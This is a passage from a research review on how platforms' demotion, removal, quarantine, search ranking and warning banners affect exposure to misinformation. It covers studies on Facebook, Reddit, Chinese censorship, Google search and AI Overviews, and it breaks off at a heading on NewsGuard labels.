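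The treatment was also small. Participants viewed about 250 posts a day on Facebook, and the intervention removed three of them. Rizoiu objects that Meta's emergency changes had already cleaned up the comparison group's feeds. They had, but if the 24% estimate applies here too, the intervention would have removed only about three and a half posts a day without those changes. The study's bigger limits are that it lasted three months and relied on volunteers, who may differ from people who would refuse to join a study run with Meta.

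The definition of an untrustworthy source matters more. The experiment treated a source as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had caught it twice, and it left all other sources' posts in place. In 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied 13,206 popular links about vaccines on Facebook from early 2021. In one of their experiments, false headlines about the COVID-19 vaccine lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reviewing New Science on Social Media Misinformation and Partisan Assortment*. But they estimated that misleading content nobody had flagged did 46 times as much damage in total as the content fact-checkers caught, Rizoiu reports. The total depends on both how persuasive an item is and how many people see it, and some unflagged stories reached enormous audiences.

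The 1.5-point effect and the null result are compatible because the two experiments measured different things. In the first, researchers showed people particular headlines and then asked them about vaccination. In the second, researchers removed a few posts a day, on any subject, from people's feeds for months and then asked about their general beliefs.

Some outcomes may also be too broad to show an effect. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* reports that an internal Facebook study of large ranking changes found no effect on users' sense of well-being, and that the researchers concluded they should ask about specific experiences instead. It is reasonable to suspect that polarization and trust in the media are also too broad, but this concern applies less to belief in particular false claims, which misinformation should affect first.

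Magdalena Wojcieszak, a co-author of the study, explains the result in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* by saying that people who encounter this content already hold strong views, which may lead them to seek it out. An editorial in the Tribune Chronicle (2026) went further, saying the material had reached a small audience "that had already made up its mind" and calling concern about misinformation "hysteria".

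Wojcieszak's explanation fits the concentration of exposure and the large role of followed sources, although an audience of 53 million accounts is not small. The experiment did not test this explanation. Beliefs would also have stayed the same if three posts a day were too few to matter, or if participants heard the same claims from friends, television and politicians.

*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) is consistent with the null result. It combined tracking of Americans' online activity with two large panel surveys, one about the 2020 election and one about the pandemic. People's use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study was observational, but it covers ordinary use of the platforms rather than a single change to the feed.

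Like the browser-extension experiments described earlier, the Facebook and Instagram experiment could not show how a platform-wide penalty would change what other people share or what publishers produce. Participants' friends kept their usual feeds, and publishers lost only a tiny part of their audience.

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) makes the argument about publishers in detail: ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn what spreads, and the supply available to everyone gradually changes. Comparing two sets of readers can't detect this change, because both draw on the same supply. The argument is plausible but needs its own evidence. The groups in the repeat-offender study kept linking to low-credibility sites at the same rate after their notices, though they had only a month to adapt and many may not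 have depended on Facebook for income.

Clementson also cites a 2026 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which the ranked feed shifted some political opinions compared with a newest-first feed. So the Facebook results do not establish that feeds never change minds. But the X experiment changed the whole feed, so it does not show that untrustworthy sources caused the shift.

Meta's role in the research is a further reason for caution. The company paid for data collection and recruitment, and 12 of the 30 authors are current or former employees. The outside lead authors took no money from Meta and had final say over the text. Their agreement let them publish whatever they found, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *New Studies Investigate Exposure to Misinformation and Deceptive Online Networks*.

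Meta had more influence over which questions the researchers could ask. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, says in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that the company would not consider experiments that required new engineering. The experiment therefore tested a measure Meta already had the tools to apply. The strikes that defined an untrustworthy source also came from Meta's system, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the measurements. None of this suggests that the researchers misreported the null result.

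### What happened when Facebook removed posts

Deletion is a harsher measure than any of these. In *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*, Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022) examined what happened when Facebook began removing anti-vaccine content in late 2020. They collected about a million posts from 488 public pages and groups, some for vaccines and some against. They used the trend before the policy to project what would have happened without it, then compared that projection with what actually happened up to February 2022.

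Posts fell by 51% on anti-vaccine pages and by 63% in anti-vaccine groups. Engagement on the pages averaged 37% below the projection but repeatedly climbed back to the earlier trend, while engagement in the groups averaged 52% above the projection. Administrators linked to one another's pages, so followers who lost one page could find another. The share of posts with such links dropped by 54% at first but had recovered by June 2021. The remaining content also got worse in some respects, with claims of severe side effects and deaths from COVID-19 vaccines making up a much larger share of posts than projected.

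The policy caught some of the wrong targets too, since posts on pro-vaccine pages fell by 26%.

Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that removals may not have reduced overall exposure to anti-vaccine content. The weak point in this conclusion is the projection, which was based on a year when no COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public. The rollout then greatly increased general interest in vaccines. Engagement in pro-vaccine groups also rose above the projection for part of 2021, so some of the recovery in anti-vaccine engagement would probably have happened under any policy. The finding that administrators rebuilt the links between their pages is better evidence that a committed community can get around removals, because it depends less on how much people were talking about vaccines.

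### Meta's reversal in 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to end third-party fact-checking in the United States, and the program stopped there that April. Community Notes, which users write, replaced it. Without fact-checkers' ratings, Facebook had no new strikes with which to identify repeat offenders and demote them. A few months later the company also withdrew the fourteen demotion rules mentioned earlier.

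Vincent and colleagues measured falls of 41% and 47% in engagement per article under the penalty. If lifting the penalty simply reversed its effect, engagement per article would rise by about 70% to 90% for websites that would otherwise be penalized. This guess covers only engagement with certain sites at certain times, not total exposure. AdNews reports a warning from Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues that exposure "could increase considerably" without formal enforcement.

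They also say their experiment offers limited guidance on what ending fact-checking will do. It removed a few posts a day from a feed where the penalties were already in force, which is different from lifting the penalties for every user and publisher at once. A company that cites the null result as proof that demotion was pointless would be overstating the evidence.

The results measured since the reversal do not show how often people see untrustworthy sources. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta loosened several policies in that period, so the reversal may not explain the increase. The link-view data that Bagchi and colleagues used for 2020 might show how often people see untrustworthy sources,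 but when they wrote in 2024, Facebook had not updated it for two years.

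## Reddit's quarantines, backlash and moves to other sites

Viewers rarely know when YouTube or Facebook has demoted something, but everyone who opens a quarantined Reddit forum sees a warning. Quarantines are therefore useful for studying backlash, meaning greater interest, distrust or hardened views that the restriction itself causes.

### How a quarantine works

Reddit relaunched the quarantine in September 2018 for forums that its average user might find highly offensive, and for forums that promote hoaxes such as Holocaust denial. *Reddit quarantined* (Copland, 2020) describes the steps. Reddit's staff write to the forum's volunteer moderators, giving the reason and a way to appeal. Reddit adds a warning screen, hides the forum from search and the front page, stops recommending it, and removes it from subscribers' feeds until they find it again and add it back. The forum also can't generate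 revenue, for instance from advertising. To get out of quarantine, the moderators must show that they have enforced stricter rules for at least a month.

Reddit quarantined forums to stop people from coming across them by accident and to get their members to change how they behaved. The best-studied quarantines concerned misogyny and threats of violence more than false information, so we can learn more from them about how communities react to a restriction than about what happens to unreliable news.

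### Fewer newcomers, the same language

Chandrasekharan and colleagues, in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, studied two of the largest quarantined forums. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with over 250,000 subscribers, on the day of the relaunch. It quarantined r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters with over 750,000 subscribers, in June 2019, after members repeatedly called for violence against police and public officials in Oregon. The researchers analyzed over 85 million posts, about 11 million from these two forums and the rest from 200 comparison forums, 100 for each, where many of the same people posted.

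They used an interrupted time series, the method of the study of YouTube links described earlier, with six months of data on each side of the quarantine. For counts of people or posts, their model produces a coefficient β that converts to a percentage:

change = e^β − 1

The reported falls in newcomers, relative to the expected number, were 79.5% at r/TheRedPill (β = −1.58) and 58% at r/The_Donald. Newcomers were people who had not posted in the forum before, as far back as the data went.

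The number of newcomers also fell in the comparison forums, by an average of 32% in one set and 41% in the other. Chandrasekharan and colleagues think the quarantines probably caused some of this decline, because those forums shared many users with the quarantined ones. If the whole decline had another cause, such as a general slowdown on Reddit, the quarantines still cut the number of newcomers by about two-thirds at r/TheRedPill and about a third at r/The_Donald. The study counted only people who posted, not those who only read.

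The quarantine had less effect on existing members. Posting fell by 52% at r/TheRedPill but did not clearly change at r/The_Donald, and neither forum's use of misogynistic or racist terms changed significantly. Copland compared the two months before the quarantine with the two months after it and found the same pattern at r/TheRedPill and at r/Braincels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate.

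| | r/TheRedPill, before | r/TheRedPill, after | r/Braincels, before | r/Braincels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments | 38,344 | 18,409 | 405,955 | 210,548 |
| Those with misogynistic terms | 9,504 | 4,710 | 111,845 | 58,907 |
| Share with misogynistic terms | 24.8% | 25.6% | 27.6% | 28.0% |

Reddit's quarantines did not change how members talked, but the amount of misogynistic material in these forums roughly halved. Word lists are a crude measure of language because they miss new slang and don't distinguish a slur from a harmless use of the same word. In *A Tale of Two Subreddits*, Shen and Rosé (2022) found that the moral language a person used in a forum depended more on how others had recently written there than on how that person had written elsewhere. This may explain why the language was so stable, since a quarantine leaves the forum open and its norms intact.

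Activity at r/The_Donald did decline somewhat over a longer period. In *Make Reddit Great Again*, Trujillo and Cresci (2022) projected the forum's earlier pattern of activity forward 30 weeks. New threads were 8.5% below the projection, and comments by core users, who had posted at least once a week for the 30 weeks before the quarantine, were 27% below it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues may have found no drop because they measured the sudden change at the date of the quarantine, when members were busy discussing it.

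### More interest in the restricted source

Some members of r/The_Donald claimed that the quarantine had helped the forum by drawing attention to it (the "Streisand effect"). The drop in newcomers suggests they were wrong. Shen and Rosé also found fewer newcomers at r/The_Donald over a shorter period, 50 days either side of the quarantine, and at r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum that Reddit quarantined in August 2019.

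This is fairly strong evidence that a quarantine does not attract new participants to a large, well-known forum. It is weaker evidence about whether a quarantine makes people curious about the forum, because neither study counted visits or web searches. An obscure forum might gain more from the publicity.

People often cite research on state censorship to support the opposite view. *Censorship is Futile* (Nabi, 2014) used web rankings and search trends to argue that blocks in Pakistan and Turkey had made the blocked content more popular. But governments tend to block sites during important events, which may themselves increase interest in the sites.

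*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) has better data, from China's block of Instagram on September 29, 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. After the block, people in mainland China could reach Instagram only with a tool such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country. In a sample of posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier number.

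China's block on Instagram taught many people to get around censorship, though it didn't make Instagram more popular. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone download rankings overnight, and its users could also open sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts from mainland China jumped by more than 600% that day. Views of blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, rose sharply.

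Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". It doesn't require anger at the government or interest in politics, and almost 80% of the accounts that the new Twitter users first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. The protests probably didn't cause the surge, because Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, and on the mainland it jumped when the block began, not when the protests did.

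They expect gateway effects mainly under three conditions:

- The restriction is sudden enough to interrupt a habit.
- People have no good substitute for what they lost.
- People are unlikely to be punished for getting around it.

China had instead slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have led users to give it up gradually. The conditions are plausible, but Hobbs and Roberts offer them as hypotheses and tested them in detail on only one block.

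*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment that gave university students in Beijing free access to blocked material they had no habit of reading. There were 1,800 students in the study, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*. Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information, but temporary encouragement did, and they kept reading after the incentives ended. "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too," Yang told the American Economic Association. Students newly exposed to the uncensored internet were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, according to a Stanford research brief, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* But students passed on little of what they learned.

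The two Chinese studies are consistent, because a small obstacle can stop people who weren't looking for the material even though people who already depend on it will go to some trouble to keep it. Demand can also change while the obstacle stays the same. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the pandemic led more people to evade censorship, and that keeping up with the crisis could expose them to unrelated sensitive topics.

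State censorship and platform demotion both make material harder to reach without destroying it. The Open Technology Fund notes that the difficulty added by China's controls has a large effect, even though determined people can overcome it. Demotion is much weaker, since anyone can still search for a demoted video or type in the address of a demoted news site without special software. The change is usually hard to notice, and a feed immediately offers something else to watch or read.

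Only one of Hobbs and Roberts's three conditions, the low risk of punishment, clearly applies to casual viewers of demoted content, so I expect little backlash from them. Loyal followers are more likely to go looking for the content, because they watch it habitually and may see no substitute. YouTube's 2019 policy exempted subscribers, so it largely avoided interrupting their habits. A quarantine falls between demotion and a national block, because it is sudden and visible but users can get past it with a click.

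The Chinese results support this reasoning about habit and demand, but we can't use them to estimate how large the effects of demotion would be. The students in Beijing had also lived with censorship, which may have reduced their interest in uncensored news.

### Movement to other forums and sites

The evidence on displacement within Reddit is mixed. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that newcomers declined in most of the comparison forums in the six months after a quarantine. Shen and Rosé chose their comparison forums in a similar way but found that newcomers to these forums increased overall in the first 50 days. They also looked for forums where active members of the quarantined forums had at least doubled their posting. Several of the top ones were about American football, television or video games. The football season began a few weeks after the r/ChapoTrapHouse quarantine, so some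 of this increase was probably unrelated to the quarantine.

Trujillo and Cresci tracked what 2,239 core users of r/The_Donald posted elsewhere on Reddit. After Reddit quarantined the forum, these users wrote 18% fewer comments in other forums than projected and started about as many threads there as before. They therefore did not make up for the quarantine by posting more in other forums.

Some moderators tried to move their members off Reddit. Eleven days after the quarantine, r/TheRedPill's moderators set up an automated comment at the top of every post, directing readers to an outside forum they also ran. They encouraged members to keep their usernames. Chandrasekharan and colleagues reported finding no official calls to leave r/TheRedPill, but they had checked pinned posts, and these calls appeared in pinned comments.

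Copland had no data from the outside forum, so he could not count how many people moved, though he thinks it reasonable to assume that "some, or many" did. A cross-platform analysis by Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no significant increase in these communities' posting on other websites after the quarantines. There is good evidence of attempts to move people, but little evidence that a quarantine alone moved them in large numbers.

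In February 2020 Reddit took harsher measures against r/The_Donald, removing several of its moderators and letting only approved users start threads. Activity stopped within weeks, and many members moved to thedonald.win, an independent site that a moderator had told them to bookmark in November 2019. Reddit banned the inactive forum in June 2020.

According to Trujillo and Cresci's summary, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that this move led to fewer posts, active users and newcomers, but more toxic language among the former r/The_Donald users. The community may also have become more extreme. Followers of Facebook's anti-vaccine pages regrouped more easily because they could do so on the same platform.

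Displacement can also cause trouble years later. Reddit banned r/CoonTown, a racist forum, in 2015, and its former members later more than doubled their posting at r/The_Donald.

### Hardened views among those who stay

The evidence is weakest on whether restrictions harden people's views. None of the Reddit studies surveyed members about their beliefs. They measured language, links and who talked to whom, all of which can change without anyone becoming more extreme.

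Trujillo and Cresci conclude that the quarantine and the later restriction made r/The_Donald's users more toxic and led them to share less factual news, but their toxicity figures are less alarming. Inside the forum, software rated 12.6% of core users' comments as severely toxic in the 30 weeks after the quarantine, compared with a projected 13.6%. The share passed its earlier level after about six months, but it had also been rising before the quarantine, so the old trend may simply have resumed.

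After the quarantine, slightly fewer of core users' comments in other forums were severely toxic than projected. After the later restriction, 9.8% were, compared with a projected 9.5%, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Shen and Rosé found no significant change in toxicity in r/The_Donald or r/ChapoTrapHouse.

The change in news sharing was larger. Before the quarantine, 67% of the news links that core users posted in other Reddit forums went to outlets in the lower half of Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings. That share rose to 72% after the quarantine and 75% after the restriction. The comparison doesn't account for any trend already under way before the quarantine, and the last period included the pandemic and a presidential campaign.

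Some of the increase may also have come from core users posting links elsewhere once they could no longer start threads in r/The_Donald, where such outlets already made up 73% of their news links. They also started about a third fewer threads in other forums after the restriction, so if the proportion of threads linking to news stayed the same, the number of links to these outlets fell by about 30% between the last two periods even though their share rose.

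Shen and Rosé found that after Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald and r/ChapoTrapHouse, people whose politics differed from the majority's posted less in both forums. The average member also had less contact with people of a different political leaning. Dissenters were already rare, at 1,351 of about 24,000 active users at r/The_Donald and 314 of about 12,500 at r/ChapoTrapHouse. A forum becomes more one-sided when its few critics leave, even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Hearing less disagreement might eventually harden members' views, but 50 days is too short to tell.

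The evidence of distrust toward Reddit is somewhat better. After Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald, submissions about it increased in r/WatchRedditDie, a right-leaning forum that documents what its members consider censorship. Their focus shifted from individual removed posts to Reddit's administrators. Submissions did not increase in the same way after Reddit quarantined r/ChapoTrapHouse, and some members celebrated that quarantine, so the anger seems to have depended on whose forum Reddit had restricted.

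Copland found similar anger on r/TheRedPill and r/Braincels, where members accused Reddit of targeting men. Some r/Braincels members welcomed the quarantine because it kept outsiders away, and said they would rather stay quarantined than change. He read the highest-scoring comments, which show what was popular in the forums but not how much members had trusted Reddit beforehand. Demoting a forum without telling anyone might have avoided this immediate anger, though secrecy also creates distrust (see "Political bias, notice and appeal").

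## Google Search and queries with few reliable results

A search engine has less freedom to demote a source than a Reddit or Facebook feed does, because it must respond to the words the user typed. If someone searches for an unreliable site by name, a results page that omits the site has failed. There may also be no better results to show for a phrase that only unreliable sites use.

A page's rank strongly affects whether people see it. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) reports that users go to the second page of results for fewer than 3% of queries on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, so moving a page from third place to eleventh is close to excluding it.

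### What Google shows and what people choose

People might read unreliable news because Google ranks it high, or because they pick it out of mostly reliable results. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) compares these explanations using data from volunteers recruited around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. A browser extension saved the result pages the volunteers saw, and other records showed which results they clicked and which sites they visited overall.

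The version of the study that *Nature* published in 2023 covers 102,114 result pages from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020 (Stening, 2023, *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan "filter bubble"*). The effect sizes below come from the 2022 preprint, which had slightly larger samples.

The partisan gap in the table is the difference between the averages for strong Republicans and strong Democrats. It uses a scale from −1 to +1 based on sharing on Twitter, like the leaning score in Yang's study of AI search. A site counted as unreliable if it was on an academic list of outlets with poor editorial practices or if NewsGuard rated it poorly.

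| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan gap in news that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Partisan gap in results people clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Partisan gap in all news people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |
| Result pages with at least one unreliable news site | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| Unreliable share of results people clicked | 2.36% | 2.03% |
| Unreliable share of all news people visited | 3.03% | 1.86% |

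In 2020, the gap in what Google showed was about the size of the difference between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in what people visited was closer to the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. Strong Republicans generally clicked on and visited more unreliable news than strong Democrats, but Google did not show them more of it. About 12% of participants accounted for 90% of all visits to unreliable news in both years.

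Clicks are the best evidence of choice, because overall visits include those that began on Facebook or another site with its own ranking system. Even after Robertson and colleagues accounted for people's search queries, strong Republicans clicked results politically further to the right than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats did not differ from independents in the same way. The percentages for unreliable news are harder to compare, because the figure for exposure is a share of result pages and the others are not.

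*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) also found little sign that Google narrows what people read. News sites drew a more politically mixed audience through Google than without it.

A much larger study found that users' choices matter on Bing too. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, analyzed about 14 billion result pages in two samples. Only 1.4% of pages in one sample and 0.9% in the other linked to a site that NewsGuard rated unreliable. Searches for such a site by name, for example "breitbart", made up less than 2% of all searches but led to about 82% of visits to unreliable sites.

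If Bing had removed every unreliable site from all its other results, visits to these sites from search would have fallen by only about 18%. Greene and colleagues conclude that ranking unreliable sites even lower would have little effect. Four of the seven authors worked at Microsoft, but their finding agrees with the independent one on Google.

Both studies measured search engines that already favored reliable sites, so neither shows that demotion in search is useless. Exposure might have been much higher if the engines hadn't favored those sites. Averages over billions of searches also reveal little about rare queries with almost no reliable pages.

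### Data voids

Golebiewski and boyd call a query with few reliable results a data void. Many are harmless, like the name of a tiny town that nobody looks up. A data void becomes a problem when people fill it with false or hateful material and then get others to search for the term.

In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that few people had ever searched for. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town and the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa, and the false claim reached the first page of search results. *Newsweek* then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media. Search engines cut the headline short, so users saw only the part that blamed Antifa.

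Demoting unreliable pages can move a reliable page up only if one exists. Suppose three pages match a query, all of them unreliable, with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. A penalty factor of 0.6 lowers the scores to 0.54, 0.48 and 0.36, and the order stays the same. If a reliable page with a score of 0.50 also matches, it ranks last without the penalty and second with it. A stronger penalty would put it first.

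Deleting bad results has a similar weakness. Golebiewski and boyd argue that it would not work in a data void, because new malicious pages can easily replace the deleted ones unless good pages exist.

Good pages may also solve the problem only for a while. The man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 wrote that he had searched for "black on white crime" and landed on a white supremacist site. News coverage of his account gave search engines better pages to show for that phrase, but white nationalists then began promoting a different one.

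### Searching to check a false story

Media literacy guides often advise people to look up a suspicious story. In 2021 the US Surgeon General's office recommended typing a health claim into a search engine to see whether a credible source had verified it, according to Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments.

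Participants read popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and rated the central claim as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer. The table shows how searching changed the percentage of ratings that were "true".

| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
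|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People encouraged to search and people not encouraged | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, with the same articles months later | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4 | As in experiment 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
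| 5 | People required to search on Google and people not required | +10.7 points | +15 points |

In the first four experiments, searching made people about 20% more likely to believe a false article. It also swayed people who had already reached an answer, not only those who were unsure. In experiment 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false switched to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false.

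Experiments 2 to 4 had no group that reconsidered an article without searching, so some of the change may have come from reconsidering alone. Experiments 1 and 5 avoid this problem because they randomly assigned people to search or not. In those two, searching raised belief in both true and false articles, but more in true ones. Searching therefore seems to have made people readier to accept whatever they were checking. That helps when the story is true, but people are most likely to follow the Surgeon General's advice when a story looks suspicious.

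Data voids, or queries with few reliable results, may explain why searching can raise belief in false articles. In experiment 5, a browser plug-in recorded the top ten results each person saw. When people searched about false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they searched about true articles. Searching clearly raised belief in false articles among people for whom at least a tenth of the results were unreliable, but made no difference among those who saw only very reliable sites.

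The query often caused the bad results. About 9% of queries were the false article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. When the article itself is excluded from the results, the figures are 57% and 18%. One article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". An unreliable site appeared for 63% of queries that included "engineered famine" and for none that used "famine" without "engineered".

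But few queries were copied headlines, so at those rates they account for only about a quarter of the queries that returned an unreliable site (0.09 × 0.77 is about 0.07, compared with 0.91 × 0.21, or about 0.19, for all other queries).

Aslett and colleagues did not assign people to good or bad results at random, so people who got bad results may have differed in other ways. For example, people with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) assigned the wording of the query at random, which comes closer to showing cause and effect. Some participants searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad", and afterward the two groups' opinions differed by 1.39 standard deviations. The differences on five other topics, such as gas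 prices and bitcoin, ranged from 0.29 to 1.08.

A further test showed that the search results changed people's opinions, not the wording of the query. Leung and Urminsky showed all participants the same balanced results about caffeine, but told some that the results came from a one-sided query and others that they came from a balanced one. The two groups' opinions did not differ. When ChatGPT answers replaced Google results, one-sided queries still moved opinions by about half a standard deviation on most topics, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. These experiments concerned open questions more than false news, so they support the mechanism but do not confirm how large the effect is for misinformation.

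The most serious objection to the work by Aslett and colleagues is that the fact-checkers often disagreed. When the researchers kept only the articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Effects are harder to detect with fewer articles, but Joel Breakstone, who researches digital literacy at Stanford, suggested to Scientific American that some of the findings may be due to confusing stories rather than search results.

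Another objection is that participants did not choose whether to search. People in the comparison groups who searched without encouragement were also more likely to believe false articles, although they may have been more inclined to believe them anyway.

In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, by contrast, 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched for information about them. They rated the videos less credible after searching, at 1.9 on average, down from 2.2. The result of Experiment 4 was the opposite, though it also concerned COVID-19, so the subject alone doesn't explain the difference. Searching can evidently help or harm, so people who are told to "look it up" also need advice on what to type.

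### Google's warning banners

When a search engine has no reliable page to replace an unreliable one, it can still warn users that reliable information is lacking. Google began putting warning banners above some results in 2020. It uses different banners to warn users that few pages match their search, that results are changing quickly, or that the results "may not have reliable information on this topic". Unlike a warning on a single post (see "Labels on sources and posts"), a banner applies to the whole page of results and doesn't single out any site.

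In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million queries from Google search links that people had shared on social media. They ran all the queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced a warning banner each time, but at least 97.9% of the banners were about results that matched the query poorly.

Low-quality banners appeared for only 301 queries (0.021%) in the first wave and 0.015% in the second. By March, about half of the original 301 had lost the banner, and 74 other queries had gained one. In June 2024 the researchers reran the 301 queries 73 times, about every four and a half hours. Forty always produced the banner, 166 never did, and 90 switched back and forth, even when the results were very similar. *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners* (Williams,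 2025) shows screenshots of two searches for "vril lizard", which refers to a conspiracy theory about mind-controlling lizards, that gave different outcomes within hours.

The low-quality banners also never appeared on searches restricted to one website, which anyone can do by adding "site:" and the site's address to a query. A person could share a link to a search for "covid vaccine detox" that covers only Natural News, a site with a quality score of zero, and people who clicked it would see no warning. Google has argued that it should respect a user's decision to seek out low-quality content, but someone who clicks a shared link may not realize that someone else restricted the results.

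In August 2024 the low-quality banners stopped appearing. Williams reports that the researchers checked on several computers in different US states and found none, and that Google had not announced a change. No banners appeared in the September wave either. The average quality score of the sites in the results rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 between the first wave and the third, so better results don't explain the change. For queries that had produced the banner in both earlier waves, average quality fell slightly after it disappeared. The study cannot show whether Google has restored the banners since.

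Google seems to have left the low-quality banner off many pages of results that deserved it, but it is harder to say how many. Robertson and colleagues trained a model on the queries that had received the banner, and it identified 29 to 58 times as many data voids as Google had. Simply counting every page of results with an average quality score of 0.5 or less gave a similar total. But fewer than a fifth of the pages that carried the banner met that definition, so Google was evidently applying a different standard. A model trained on inconsistent banners will also learn some of their inconsistency, so the multiple is only a rough guide.

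The queries came from social media posts, some from as early as 2006, so the percentages do not describe ordinary searches. The study also did not measure whether the banners changed what anyone clicked or believed.

### AI Overviews on two conspiracy theories

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's AI writes from web pages and displays above the ordinary results. They spread quickly to subjects where misinformation is common. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared the same searches in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share of COVID-19 queries answered by AI rose from 1% to over 66%.

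In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared AI overviews with ordinary search results on two topics over a week in January 2026. One was "chemtrails", the belief, dating from the 1990s, that aircraft trails are part of a secret program to change the weather. The other was 15-minute cities, a planning idea in which residents live close to everything they need, which conspiracy theorists describe as a global elite's plan to monitor and confine people. The researchers wrote some queries in neutral terms and others in believers' language, such as "15 minute city segregation".

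The overviews for believers' queries generally rejected the conspiracy theory on both topics, but often did little more than call it misinformation. On chemtrails, they rarely mentioned the theory at all. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One described critics as "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". The ordinary results for believers' queries also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. The overviews tended to include more commercial sources, and one cited an Amazon page selling a book by a prominent conspiracy theorist.

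Kasianenko and colleagues take the better result on chemtrails as proof that Google can build effective safeguards. Google did demote problematic chemtrails results after researchers criticized it in 2015. But writers have also had about three decades to debunk chemtrails, while the claims about 15-minute cities are newer and reliable writers may never have used phrases like "15 minute city segregation". The comparison can't separate the effect of Google's safeguards from the effect of having more reliable pages to rank, and it covers only two topics in one week. If the supply of reliable pages matters most, extending the safeguards to newer theories would help less than Kasianenko and colleagues hope.

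A Google spokesperson said that AI overviews, like ordinary search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". In a data void, where a query has few reliable results, that matching can turn up unreliable pages. An overview may make the problem worse, because ordinary results show that a claim comes from a Facebook post, while an overview can combine that post with a planning department's website in a single paragraph.

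An AI assistant that writes its own queries can reword the user's question, which a search engine that matches the user's words cannot do. Asked about the "engineered famine", it could search for "famine" and "COVID lockdowns" instead. In experiment 5, the queries without "engineered" returned no unreliable sites. But rewording can also change the question. An earlier stage of the chemtrails research found that a search for "fake clouds" could produce an overview about geoengineering, the study of deliberate ways to counter climate change. Bruns (2025) notes in *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* that such an answer may suggest that the conspiracy theory has a basis in real practice. If no reliable page addresses the user's actual question, an assistant can also decline to answer for lack of sources (see "Telling an assistant which sources to trust: Iceland's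 EU service and Grok").

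## Labels on sources and posts

A platform or assistant can also show an unreliable page with a warning label. A label alone doesn't hide the page or lower its rank, so it works only if readers notice it, believe it and act on it.

A source label describes a publisher's record and appears with everything it publishes, while a claim label describes one post or story. A new article from a rated site carries the site's rating immediately, but that rating is weak evidence about whether the article is true. A claim label directly addresses whether a post or story is true, but someone has to check the claim first, and many people may see it in the meantime.

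### A trial of NewsGuard's icons

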